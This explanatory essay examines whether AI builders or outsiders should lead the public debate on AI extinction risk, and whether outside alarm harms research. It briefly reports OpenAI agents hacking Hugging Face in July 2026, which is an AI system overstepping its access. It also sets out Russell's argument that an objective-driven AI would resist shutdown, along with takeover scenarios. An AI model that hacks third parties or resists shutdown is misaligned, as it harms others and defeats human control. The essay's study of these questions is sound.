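# Experts and Outsiders in the Public Debate on AI Risk, and Whether Outside Criticism Restricts Research

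## How the dispute arose and how the two sides changed places

The public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence has long included a dispute over who is qualified to take part. Some participants design and train machine-learning systems, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many others, including philosophers, physicists, bloggers, senators and investors, have never done so. For more than a decade, people in each group have told people in the other that they do not understand the problem. Some researchers also say that frightened outsiders could cause the field to lose its funding or its freedom to work.

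The first group, called builders here, design, train or do technical research on machine-learning systems. Outsiders speak publicly about AI risk without having done such work, whatever their expertise in other fields. "AI risk" covers any harm AI might cause, from biased hiring software today to human extinction. "Extinction risk" is the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all humans. People often estimate its probability, which they call p(doom). Many participants think AI risk is serious but extinction risk is a fantasy, so it matters which of the two a speaker means.

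### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, and explained why in a thread on X. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he was a Cambridge-trained mathematician who had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". The post had more than 150 million views within three days, according to Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

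Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (making an AI system's aims match what people want), replied almost at once that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* gives a fuller version of his reply, in which he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arising once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, where he said that current models carried no risk of extinction. Both men were therefore forecasting the behavior of machines that nobody had built yet, and their daily work on existing models bears on that forecast only indirectly.

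The next day Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning, appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight*. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and then that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". The first half of that answer got much less attention than the second. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, went further on timing. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* collected nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who had publicly warned of the danger within 72 hours. Several still worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The other eight make it hard to call Coxon a lone eccentric,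 but because they chose to speak up, they tell us little about what share of lab staff agree.

The dispute became political within the week. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development and for outside evaluators embedded in the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, but President Trump refused, arguing that a slowdown might give China the lead. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes an unlikely alliance between the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, who shared a conference stage to demand restrictions. By then, OpenAI had paused some of its development work over security concerns.

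Other people questioned the forecasters' expertise instead of the forecast. Clement Delangue runs Hugging Face, an AI software-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had hacked in July. He wrote that asking Coxon about extinction was like "asking your AC guy about climate change". Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'* reports his remark and Nvidia chief Jensen Huang's flat rejection of Coxon's comments. Philip Ball complained in Prospect that almost nobody had examined where the claims came from, because everyone assumed that the people who make a technology must know best about it. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) is blunter about the lab employees and their percentages: "don't mistake their confidence for knowledge".

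Some critics suspected a sales pitch. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, argued in GZERO Media that companies preparing to go public profit when people think their product is all-powerful. Whether or not that charge is true of the companies, it fits Coxon badly. He told Axios, in an interview summarized in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he left Anthropic with no stock, because he had been there four months and none vests before six. He did keep shares in OpenAI, but in November, after people on social media had mocked him for it, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organizations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

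### 2014 to 2018: outsiders warn, builders object

Twelve years earlier, the complaint was directed at the other side. The best-known warnings about extinction came from people who had never trained a model. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Musk, who had made his money in payments, cars and rockets, called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, had been making the argument for years to a much smaller audience.

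Many AI developers answered that these men did not understand the technology. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, was equally dismissive and still is. Outsiders also accused each other of ignorance. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, who like Musk was not a machine-learning researcher, called talk of AI doomsday irresponsible, and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

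Some of the people building AI were also worried about it in those years. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, reports that Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence might destroy humanity as early as 2013, before he had a company to promote. In 2016 Amodei and Christiano co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with others. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) cites a *New Yorker* interview from the same year in which Altman said he kept guns, gold and gas masks against several possible disasters, including "A.I. that attacks us". The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) traces the founding of OpenAI in 2015 partly to its backers' fear of what Google would do with the technology. But these people were either little known to the public or, like Altman, not yet famous for AI,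 so a newspaper reader in 2016 would have thought that the people worrying about AI were outsiders.

### 2023: the turn

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced AI systems. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, but a critic could still describe the signatories as mostly people who had already been warning about AI risk.

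In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the end of the month, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it. So did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honor) with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed too, so the heads of three leading AI companies had now endorsed a claim that outsiders had been laughed at for making.

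The sentence included no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen. Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand could sign it as easily as someone who thought it was one in two. It therefore provides little evidence about the size of the risk, but it is strong evidence against the idea that only ignorant people worry about it.

The builders' warnings lost momentum afterwards. Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* recounts that by mid-2025 Altman had softened and was describing progress as gradual and manageable. That August, many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing. In December, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* described the people worried about AI risk as on the defensive. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Nine months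 later, Coxon posted his thread.

### Builders and outsiders on both sides

By the autumn of 2026 anyone who wanted a builder to quote could find one for either view, and the same went for outsiders.

| | Warn of extinction | Doubt it, or think it the wrong thing to discuss |
|---|---|---|
| **Builders** | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Evan Hubinger, Jacob Coxon | Yann LeCun, Timnit Gebru, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor |
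| **Outsiders** | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander | Steven Pinker, Ian Bremmer, Marc Andreessen |

Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's ethics team, is among those who want attention on the harms AI already causes. Narayanan and Kapoor, also computer scientists, argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that no estimate of p(doom), the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, has a validated method behind it. The psychologist Pinker thinks the doom scenarios rest on a confused idea of intelligence, and Alexander answers him point by point in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Neither Pinker nor Alexander has trained a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day), and neither appears to think this disqualifies him from the debate.

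Executives are hard to classify as experts or outsiders. Altman runs OpenAI and Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips most AI firms use, so the press counts both among the people who make AI, though neither is a machine-learning researcher. Even though the press groups them together, they disagree about AI risk.

In 2016, someone who followed the rule "listen to the people who build it" would have heard from the builders journalists usually called that talk of extinction was silly. In 2026, the same person would have heard a Nobel laureate and the alignment lead of a major lab put the risk at around 10% or higher, although LeCun disagreed.

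That alone does not make it a bad rule. Experts ought to change their minds when the evidence changes, and Hinton says he did. In 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of his *Newsnight* appearance, he says he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. If everyone who builds AI and is alarmed by it had a history like his, the shift since 2016 would be good evidence that working with these systems leads people to fear them.

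Many AI builders who worry about its risks did not become worried through building it. Amodei was worried before Anthropic existed, and Hubinger worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, before he joined the company. Part of the apparent shift among builders toward the outsiders' view therefore comes from people who already held that view becoming builders. Alexander uses Amodei's history to show that the warnings are sincere, and it does show that. But because Anthropic's founders were already worried, the number of worried staff there is poor evidence of what people learn from building AI.

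### What a person can know without building

"You have never built one" is not a complete answer to an outsider, because a person can discuss a field competently with its practitioners without doing the work. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, called this ability interactional expertise in the early 2000s and distinguished it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of the field.

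Collins was himself the best example of his idea. He had spent decades among the physicists who hunt for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space and time. In a 2006 test, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each wrote answers to the same questions about the field, and nine other researchers in the field compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which was the physicist, and the other two picked Collins. Even so, he could not have built a detector. A good science journalist who has covered one field for twenty years is often in a similar position.

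Some outsiders who lack contributory expertise can still follow the technical argument, while others plainly can't. The only way to tell is to look at what they say.

The distinction also limits the builders' authority, because contributory expertise is narrow. Coxon's was in pretraining. When interviewers pressed him on how AI might kill everyone, he mentioned a synthesized virus and a hacking spree against critical infrastructure, but he is an outsider on both viruses and power grids. Josh Marshall writes in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* that most of the insiders who predict doom know very little about the areas they expect it to come from. Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, nonetheless found Coxon's account of how people inside the two labs think "disconcerting (and plausible)". Coxon seems to be a good witness to what his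 colleagues said in private, but much less reliable on what will happen by the end of the decade.

### Who may speak, who should be believed, who should decide

Much of the dispute comes from treating these three questions as one. Delangue's joke about the air-conditioning man was about who should be believed; he was not proposing to stop Coxon from posting. Someone with every right to speak may have no special claim to be believed, and even if they are right about the danger, they may not be entitled to decide for everyone else how much of it to accept.

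Coxon asked people to believe him because he had been an insider, but he argued that insiders should not be the ones to decide. He wrote that the race to superintelligence was a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". By November he was telling AFP, "It's a political problem now, not a technical problem."

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the opposite direction, from the claim that extinction estimates are guesses to the conclusion that governments should not base burdensome policy on them. That conclusion depends on their political premise that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs which reasonable people can reject. Skill at training models would not settle a disagreement over this premise, because someone could accept everything they say about the estimates and still reject it, for instance on the grounds that waiting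 for agreement also gambles with other people's lives.

Three broad positions have emerged on these questions. Some builders and investors think the people who understand the systems should lead the discussion, and that alarm from people who don't understand them damages research. Others reply that knowing how to build a system does not tell you how it will affect the world, so an argument about risk should be judged on its merits, whoever makes it. A third group thinks the people who will have to live with AI should decide what happens to it, and that people in the industry get too much credit, whether they are selling the technology or warning against it.

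## The case that builders should lead and that outside alarm harms research

People who want builders to lead the discussion of AI risk give two reasons. The first is that building a machine teaches a person where it fails, which nobody learns from watching a demonstration. The second is that frightened people demand bad rules and cut useful research, so everyone loses the benefits of AI even if the danger was never real. These reasons are independent, because a philosopher who understood AI perfectly could still frighten a legislature into a bad decision.

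### What building teaches

Rodney Brooks has made the first argument more carefully than most. He used to run MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and he founded iRobot, which sells robot vacuum cleaners, so he has experience making machines that have to work in people's homes. His 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, lists common errors in forecasts about AI. One is to assume that a machine that can do a task has the wider ability a person doing the same task would have.

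His example is a program that labels a photo as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who said that could also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether you can eat one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The labeling programs of 2017 could not answer any questions. Their makers knew this because they had trained the programs only to label pictures. Someone who had seen only the caption might reasonably have thought the program knew what a park was.

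Brooks thinks the word "learning" misleads people in the same way. When a newspaper reports that a program has learned to play Go, readers imagine it learned as a person would, but a rule change that a human player would barely notice could defeat the program. He also criticizes people who make forecasts by simply extending a curve. Between 2002 and 2007, the storage on a $400 iPod rose from 10 gigabytes to 160, figures Brooks used when asking sponsors for money. If the trend had continued, a $400 iPod would have held 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The iPhone with the most storage that year held 256 gigabytes, because hardly anyone needed more than that for songs and photos.

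In 2015, Andrew Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point was about method as well as timing, since people can do little about crowding in a settlement before they know what it will look like. Yann LeCun made the argument more fully on X in May 2024. He wrote that someone needed at least the beginnings of a design for a machine smarter than a house cat before anyone could work out how to control machines much smarter than people. He compared demanding such control now to asking people in 1925, before the jet engine was invented, to make long-haul jet travel safe, which engineers later did through decades of work on real airliners.

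Brooks has continued to argue that the world is not on the verge of replacing coders, truck drivers or scientists with machines, as quoted on the blog of Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive. People in AI have made such predictions since the 1950s, and the only difference Brooks saw this time was that the expectations had "leaked out into the world at large."

### Asking the builders

If building AI gives people this kind of judgment, it makes sense to ask many builders. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, did this in March 2016 because he was annoyed by the attention Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was getting. On his behalf, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows, a rank it gives to researchers with a long record of important work.

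The survey had one question. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results from the 80 fellows who replied, 41% of those asked:

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
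| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published this under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity, but the question was about dates and did not mention danger. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, answered "more than 25 years" and is very worried about superintelligence, as he and Allan Dafoe explained in their reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Three-quarters of the fellows who replied to the poll expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. The poll is decent evidence that senior researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was a long way off, but it is almost no evidence of whether they were afraid of it.

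Builders have also complained about survey questions that they think encourage alarm. AI Impacts later asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and half of those who answered said 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that merely asking this promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He may be right, but a skeptic who accepts his point should be just as suspicious when a pollster asks only for a date and then reports that nobody is worried.

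### How far the knowledge reaches

The Frisbee example has aged badly, since any ordinary chatbot in 2026 can tell you whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Brooks was right about the programs he described, and his general rule is still a good one, because success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. But he also called the success of deep learning "an isolated event" and wrote that research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as agents that operate much like beings in the world, was mostly stuck on problems 50 years old. He allowed that other breakthroughs might come and said no law fixed how often. His thorough knowledge of the machines of 2017 did not enable him to predict what machines would do in 2023.

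The argument from knowledge therefore applies to future systems only if whatever makes today's systems fail will make later ones fail too. This may be true of a particular weakness, but a builder has to argue for it case by case.

The argument has a different problem with social effects, because some of the relevant knowledge doesn't come from building AI. Brooks makes a strong case that new technology spreads slowly through industry, which helps in predicting how fast robots will take jobs. Factories all over the world still run on a kind of controller introduced in 1968, which technicians program as though it were a network of electromechanical relays, and in 2017 even Tesla was trying to hire people who could do it. But Brooks learned how slowly factories change by visiting them, and a plant manager could have told him the same thing without having trained a model. Brooks himself complains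 that many AI researchers don't know this.

Brooks's essay is therefore hard to use against outsiders, because he accuses his colleagues of most of the same mistakes. He is also impatient with people who tell him that he doesn't understand how powerful AGI will be. "That is not an argument," he writes. He is right, and the same is true when a builder tells a philosopher that he doesn't understand how limited the machines are. In either case the speaker should say what the other person has missed. Brooks did that with his Frisbee questions, so an outsider could check his point in 2017 and see a few years later that it no longer applied.

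On extinction, Brooks argues that long before anyone builds an evil superintelligence, some machines will be merely unpleasant, and people will adjust both the machines and the world as they go. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit the first half of that prediction fairly well. Whether people adjust in time depends on companies and governments, and a career in robotics doesn't help much in predicting what they will do.

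Some builders are alarmed too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. According to New Humanist, LeCun thinks an asteroid strike is more likely. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Yet LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory in Toronto in the 1980s, and both men made their names with deep learning. Few people have had more similar experience of building AI, so that experience can't explain much of their disagreement.

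Someone who thinks builders should lead could fairly reply that Hinton is unusual, or that Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger were already worried before they joined a leading lab. But they would then be choosing which builders to trust based on something other than their work building AI.

### Fear, money and rules

Mark Zuckerberg's complaint about Elon Musk in July 2017 was mostly that fear of AI would hold back its benefits. Musk had just told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization and that they should regulate it early. Zuckerberg, answering questions on Facebook Live, said that anyone who argued against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis for sick people. Musk's jibe about how little Zuckerberg understood did not address this argument, because someone who understands very little about AI could still be right that delaying it would lead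 to deaths.

The same worry had come up forty years earlier. In 1976, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers should not do some things, such as psychotherapy, even if they can. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote a furious review. Physics Today (1977) printed a letter from a reader who thought it very unfortunate that McCarthy had reviewed the book.

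In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), McCarthy explained his fear that Weizenbaum's criticism could lead to restrictions on research. Weizenbaum had called some research "obscene", which McCarthy took to include the work of Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who was trying to get computers to give therapy. McCarthy wrote that once people regard a line of research as obscene, many of them start to ask how to prevent it, and that some had already made proposals. He believed that people in the "technology assessment" movement wanted the power to approve or reject scientific work and that Weizenbaum was helping them. He asked how a poor graduate student in AI could be sure of not committing an obscenity, and whether scientists didn't have some reason to fear what would happen if Senator Kennedy read Weizenbaum's book. He also asked Weizenbaum whether support for AI research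 should continue.

He had reason to worry about funding, since British AI research had suffered after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill three years earlier. But he seems to have thought the threat went well beyond grants. His unfinished notes from that March, *Threats to Freedom of Scientific Inquiry* (1976), list topics for a conference. The list includes Lysenkoism, the campaign that wrecked Soviet genetics under Stalin, along with Lewis Mumford and Theodore Roszak, two critics of technology whose ideas he thought Weizenbaum was repeating.

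Weizenbaum (1976) rejected this portrayal in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He pointed out that he had set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become, and that he thought people should discuss dangerous views instead of suppressing them. He did not call for an end to AI funding in the reply. But McCarthy was partly worried about what readers such as senators might do with Weizenbaum's book, and Weizenbaum could not control that.

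Weizenbaum was a builder himself. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. So this early complaint that alarm endangers AI research was one builder's complaint about another. A third builder, Benjamin Kuipers at MIT, told McCarthy that he had liked the review. But he also sent McCarthy *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), in which he wrote that the book's shrill accusations obscured some important concerns.

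In September 2016, a panel of mostly AI researchers published the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which is meant to assess the field every few years for a century. The panel saw no imminent threat to humankind. It warned that a society that treated AI mainly with fear and suspicion would make mistakes that slowed AI's development or drove it underground, and that this would hinder research on making AI safe. The effect on safety research gives even people who are terrified of AI a reason to care how they talk about it.

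In January 2016, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" predicting an AI apocalypse. The award was decided by a public vote, and ITIF named Musk and Stephen Hawking among the alarmists. Its president, the economist Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither man was really a Luddite, but he worried that they were turning the public against AI and making politicians less willing to fund research on it. Despite his alarm, Musk was funding AI research himself. One month before the award, he had helped found OpenAI, whose backers had pledged a billion dollars.

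In 2024, builders such as LeCun and Ng objected to California's SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. LeCun said that regulating AI research in this way rested on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few delusional think tanks. Ng argued that the bill regulated a technology when it should have regulated its uses. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, he said, and it makes little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb.

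Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labeled pictures helped start the deep-learning boom, wrote in Fortune that the bill would hurt universities and small companies. Universities do not train $100 million models, but academics rely on models that large companies release for anyone to download and modify. A company that might be liable for what strangers do with its model has a reason to stop releasing it. Li's objection is the most useful of the three because she said who would be hurt and how, so others could check her claim. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

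After Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026, the columnist Michael Lind made much the same case in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (2026), arguing that rushed regulation is bad regulation. Like Ng, he wants governments to deal with the uses of AI in medicine, commerce and national security one at a time, mainly through existing laws. He noted that President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, had both just said that existing law could deal with dangerous AI, though they agree on very little.

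Lind is a political writer, and the article's example of someone using apocalyptic language is Amodei, who runs an AI company, so here an outsider is telling a builder to calm down. The argument from consequences allows this. If alarm damages research, alarm from a Nobel laureate or the head of a lab ought to do more damage than alarm from a blogger, because legislators are more likely to listen. The argument gives builders a reason to avoid raising alarm themselves, but it doesn't show that they should lead.

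### What would show that alarm does harm

A warning can do harm and still be true. Saying publicly that a bank is short of cash may cause a panic that makes the bank collapse, even if the warning is accurate. Similarly, McCarthy could have been right about what senators would do with Weizenbaum's book while Weizenbaum was right about computer therapists. The risk of harm is a reason to be careful about how to warn people and what to ask for. New Humanist, for example, fears that panic about superintelligence could lead democracies to pass oppressive laws, but it does not ask the pessimists to be quiet. It wants AI laws to be narrow, publicly debated and easy to reverse, and it criticizes the European Union's AI Act for having no firm expiry date that would force lawmakers to reconsider it.

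Whether alarm harms research is an empirical question, and it is easy to get the causes wrong. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at a nearly opposite accusation, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and so distracts people from present harms. They asked whether investment had grown, whether the talk had caused the growth, and whether the talk distracted anyone. Funding for generative AI had risen almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear was the cause. They thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had led to both the money and the fear. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI training, but that doesn't make their questions less useful.

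The boom in AI investment makes it hard to believe the claim that alarm has left AI as a whole short of money. But an unpopular topic at a university could still have lost its only grant because of alarm, even as investors put money into chatbots. To show that this had happened, someone would need to find the grant and some record of the funder's reasons, since funders also cut research when it disappoints them or when they run out of money.

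Testing Li's prediction would require checking whether, after a law like SB 1047 takes effect, the companies it covers stop releasing models that similar companies elsewhere still release. The best evidence for the Stanford panel's warning would be safety researchers who lost funding or access because of public fear, or who said in a confidential survey that they had dropped a topic to avoid controversy. Companies' testimony about what a proposed rule would do to them is worth less because they would bear the burden, though they also know the most about it. Even a well-documented loss would have to be weighed against any harm the rule prevented, which is much harder to measure because it didn't happen.

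## The case that building skill does not settle questions of risk

People who reject the builders' claim to lead the debate argue that builders' knowledge of AI systems doesn't cover enough of the question of risk, though they rarely deny that builders know those systems best.

### The reply to Etzioni

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell made an early version of this case in 2016, in their MIT Technology Review reply to Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had promised to report what "the people who should really know" thought of the threat from AI, but his poll asked only about timing. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was attacking, had asked about the threat in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI on humanity would be "on balance bad"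 or "extremely bad". Because "on balance bad" covers many outcomes short of catastrophe, we can't tell from this result how many feared extinction. It does show that worry was common among leading AI researchers at least two years before the reply.

Etzioni used researchers' answers about when superintelligence would arrive to judge whether they were worried about it. He treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so anyone who expected superintelligence later than that counted as unworried. That would include even Bostrom, who thought the researchers' answers gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell replied that, by the same reasoning, we should also ignore climate change.

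Russell returned to the point three years later in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, using the example of an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take. He also answered Andrew Ng's joke about Mars by saying that the world is already putting huge resources into getting there, with little thought about what people will breathe when they arrive.

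Nobody needs to have built an AI system to make these points. A political scientist is at least as well placed as a roboticist to judge whether a poll supports its headline, since that is a question about surveys. Dafoe wasn't neutral, though, because he was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom ran. Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but still thought his poll had contributed useful data.

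### A subject without a field

Karnofsky (2021), in *AI Timelines*, says that nobody is an expert on this, including the people who build AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a very different future, at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He then asked why no expert consensus supported or contradicted him, and concluded that no field of experts is devoted to the topics his claims covered.

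Karnofsky listed the questions his forecast depended on and the disciplines relevant to each. Comparing an AI model with a brain requires neuroscience as well as computer science. Judging whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year requires growth economics and economic history. No single job or credential covers the whole list. He thought that relying only on AI researchers would be like asking solar-power developers, or oil companies, to forecast climate change. They have some of the relevant knowledge, but inventing things is a different activity from forecasting.

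The lack of an established field is a problem for Karnofsky too. He imagines a skeptic who finds the discussion small and insular, and who wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticized each other's work and reached agreement. He admits he has felt much the same. He answers that there may not be time to wait, but this will convince only people who already find his dates plausible. He also argues that every true idea starts without a consensus, so anyone who ignores all such ideas will never be early to anything important. This second argument is a good reason to investigate a claim but a much weaker reason to believe it.

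Open Philanthropy did try to make up for the missing field. It sent its report on computing costs to machine-learning researchers and its report on economic growth to economists. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critical review of his essay, found that people it judged to be credible experts had reviewed all but two of the underlying reports. But the foundation commissioned those reviews itself, and no discipline had experts who could review the last step, in which Karnofsky combined the reports' conclusions.

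Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, raised the same problem from the optimists' side in a 2023 column in the Star Tribune. He thought Americans had trusted the wrong experts during the pandemic, when public health officials dominated decisions whose economic costs they had no training to judge. He feared that people would make the same mistake with AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton's remarks about unemployment had lowered Cowen's opinion of his judgment, because Hinton did not seem to engage with what economists know about automation. Cowen also asked who is an expert on how many AI systems might check and balance one another, as human institutions do. He thought answering that would take political science as well as computer science.

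Cowen is right that Hinton has no special authority on jobs. But Cowen also says that even very impressive AI systems probably won't have all the skills needed to destroy or enslave us. This is partly a forecast about machines, and an economist has no special authority on machines. To his credit, he says that he is working from prior beliefs, such as that decentralized societies are fairly robust, and he admits that he can't quite say who would be an expert at judging whose priors are better.

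A popular version of the argument on internet forums uses the printing press. According to this argument, a master mechanic from Gutenberg's day would have been a poor guide to what printing would do to Europe, so we should listen less to Yann LeCun about AI and more to someone like the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The claim about the mechanic is easy to accept, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the example includes no historian who foresaw the effects of printing. Even if building a technology and predicting its effects are different skills, there may be nobody who is good at predicting them.

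In *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them*, Reiner Grundmann, who studies science and technology at the University of Nottingham, distinguishes specialists, who apply known rules to known problems, from commentators, who interpret events for a wide public. By this distinction, Hinton is a specialist on neural networks and a commentator on unemployment, though he speaks on both as a Nobel laureate. Grundmann adds that specialists are of little help once a question involves uncertainty and conflicting values. That goes too far for AI, because some of the most uncertain questions about it are technical.

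### One claim, five premises

The usual argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction has at least five parts, and different people know about each.

| Premise | Knowledge that bears on it | The builder's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems will be built | Machine learning, chip supply, investment | Large for the next few years, smaller after that |
| They will pursue goals their makers did not intend | Machine learning, philosophy | Large on what training produces, small on the logic |
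| They will be able to act on those goals | Biology, computer security, military affairs | Large on what a system can do in a test, small on what would follow |
| People will fail to stop them | Computer security, the study of accidents and organizations | Moderate |
| Institutions will not prevent deployment | Politics, law, economics, history | Very small |

The second premise raises a question that looks technical but is mixed. LeCun has said that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that a machine pursuing almost any objective will resist shutdown, because it would fail at the objective if someone switched it off. Rodney Brooks has argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it would understand the problems it was causing. Russell thinks it might understand them and carry on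 anyway, if avoiding them wasn't part of its objective. Greater skill need not change a machine's objectives, just as a self-driving car doesn't start refusing to visit certain addresses as it becomes a better driver.

A philosopher can check this reasoning as well as an engineer can, and Russell traces part of it to David Hume. But the reasoning starts from a machine that optimizes a fixed objective, which Russell calls the standard model of AI. How well that model describes a chatbot that learned from human writing is a factual question, and someone who trains chatbots knows more about it than a philosopher does.

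On the third premise, a builder can test whether a model gives correct instructions for altering a virus, but it takes a virologist to judge whether the altered virus would spread. Cowen's doubt also concerns this premise, since he thinks intelligence has many dimensions and isn't the main thing that decides who wins in human affairs. Russell had already answered a similar argument with the example of the chimpanzee, which probably has a better short-term memory than we do and survives only because we let it. The example shows that a species can lose control of its future to another without being worse at everything, but not that a machine's particular strengths would be the ones that give it control.

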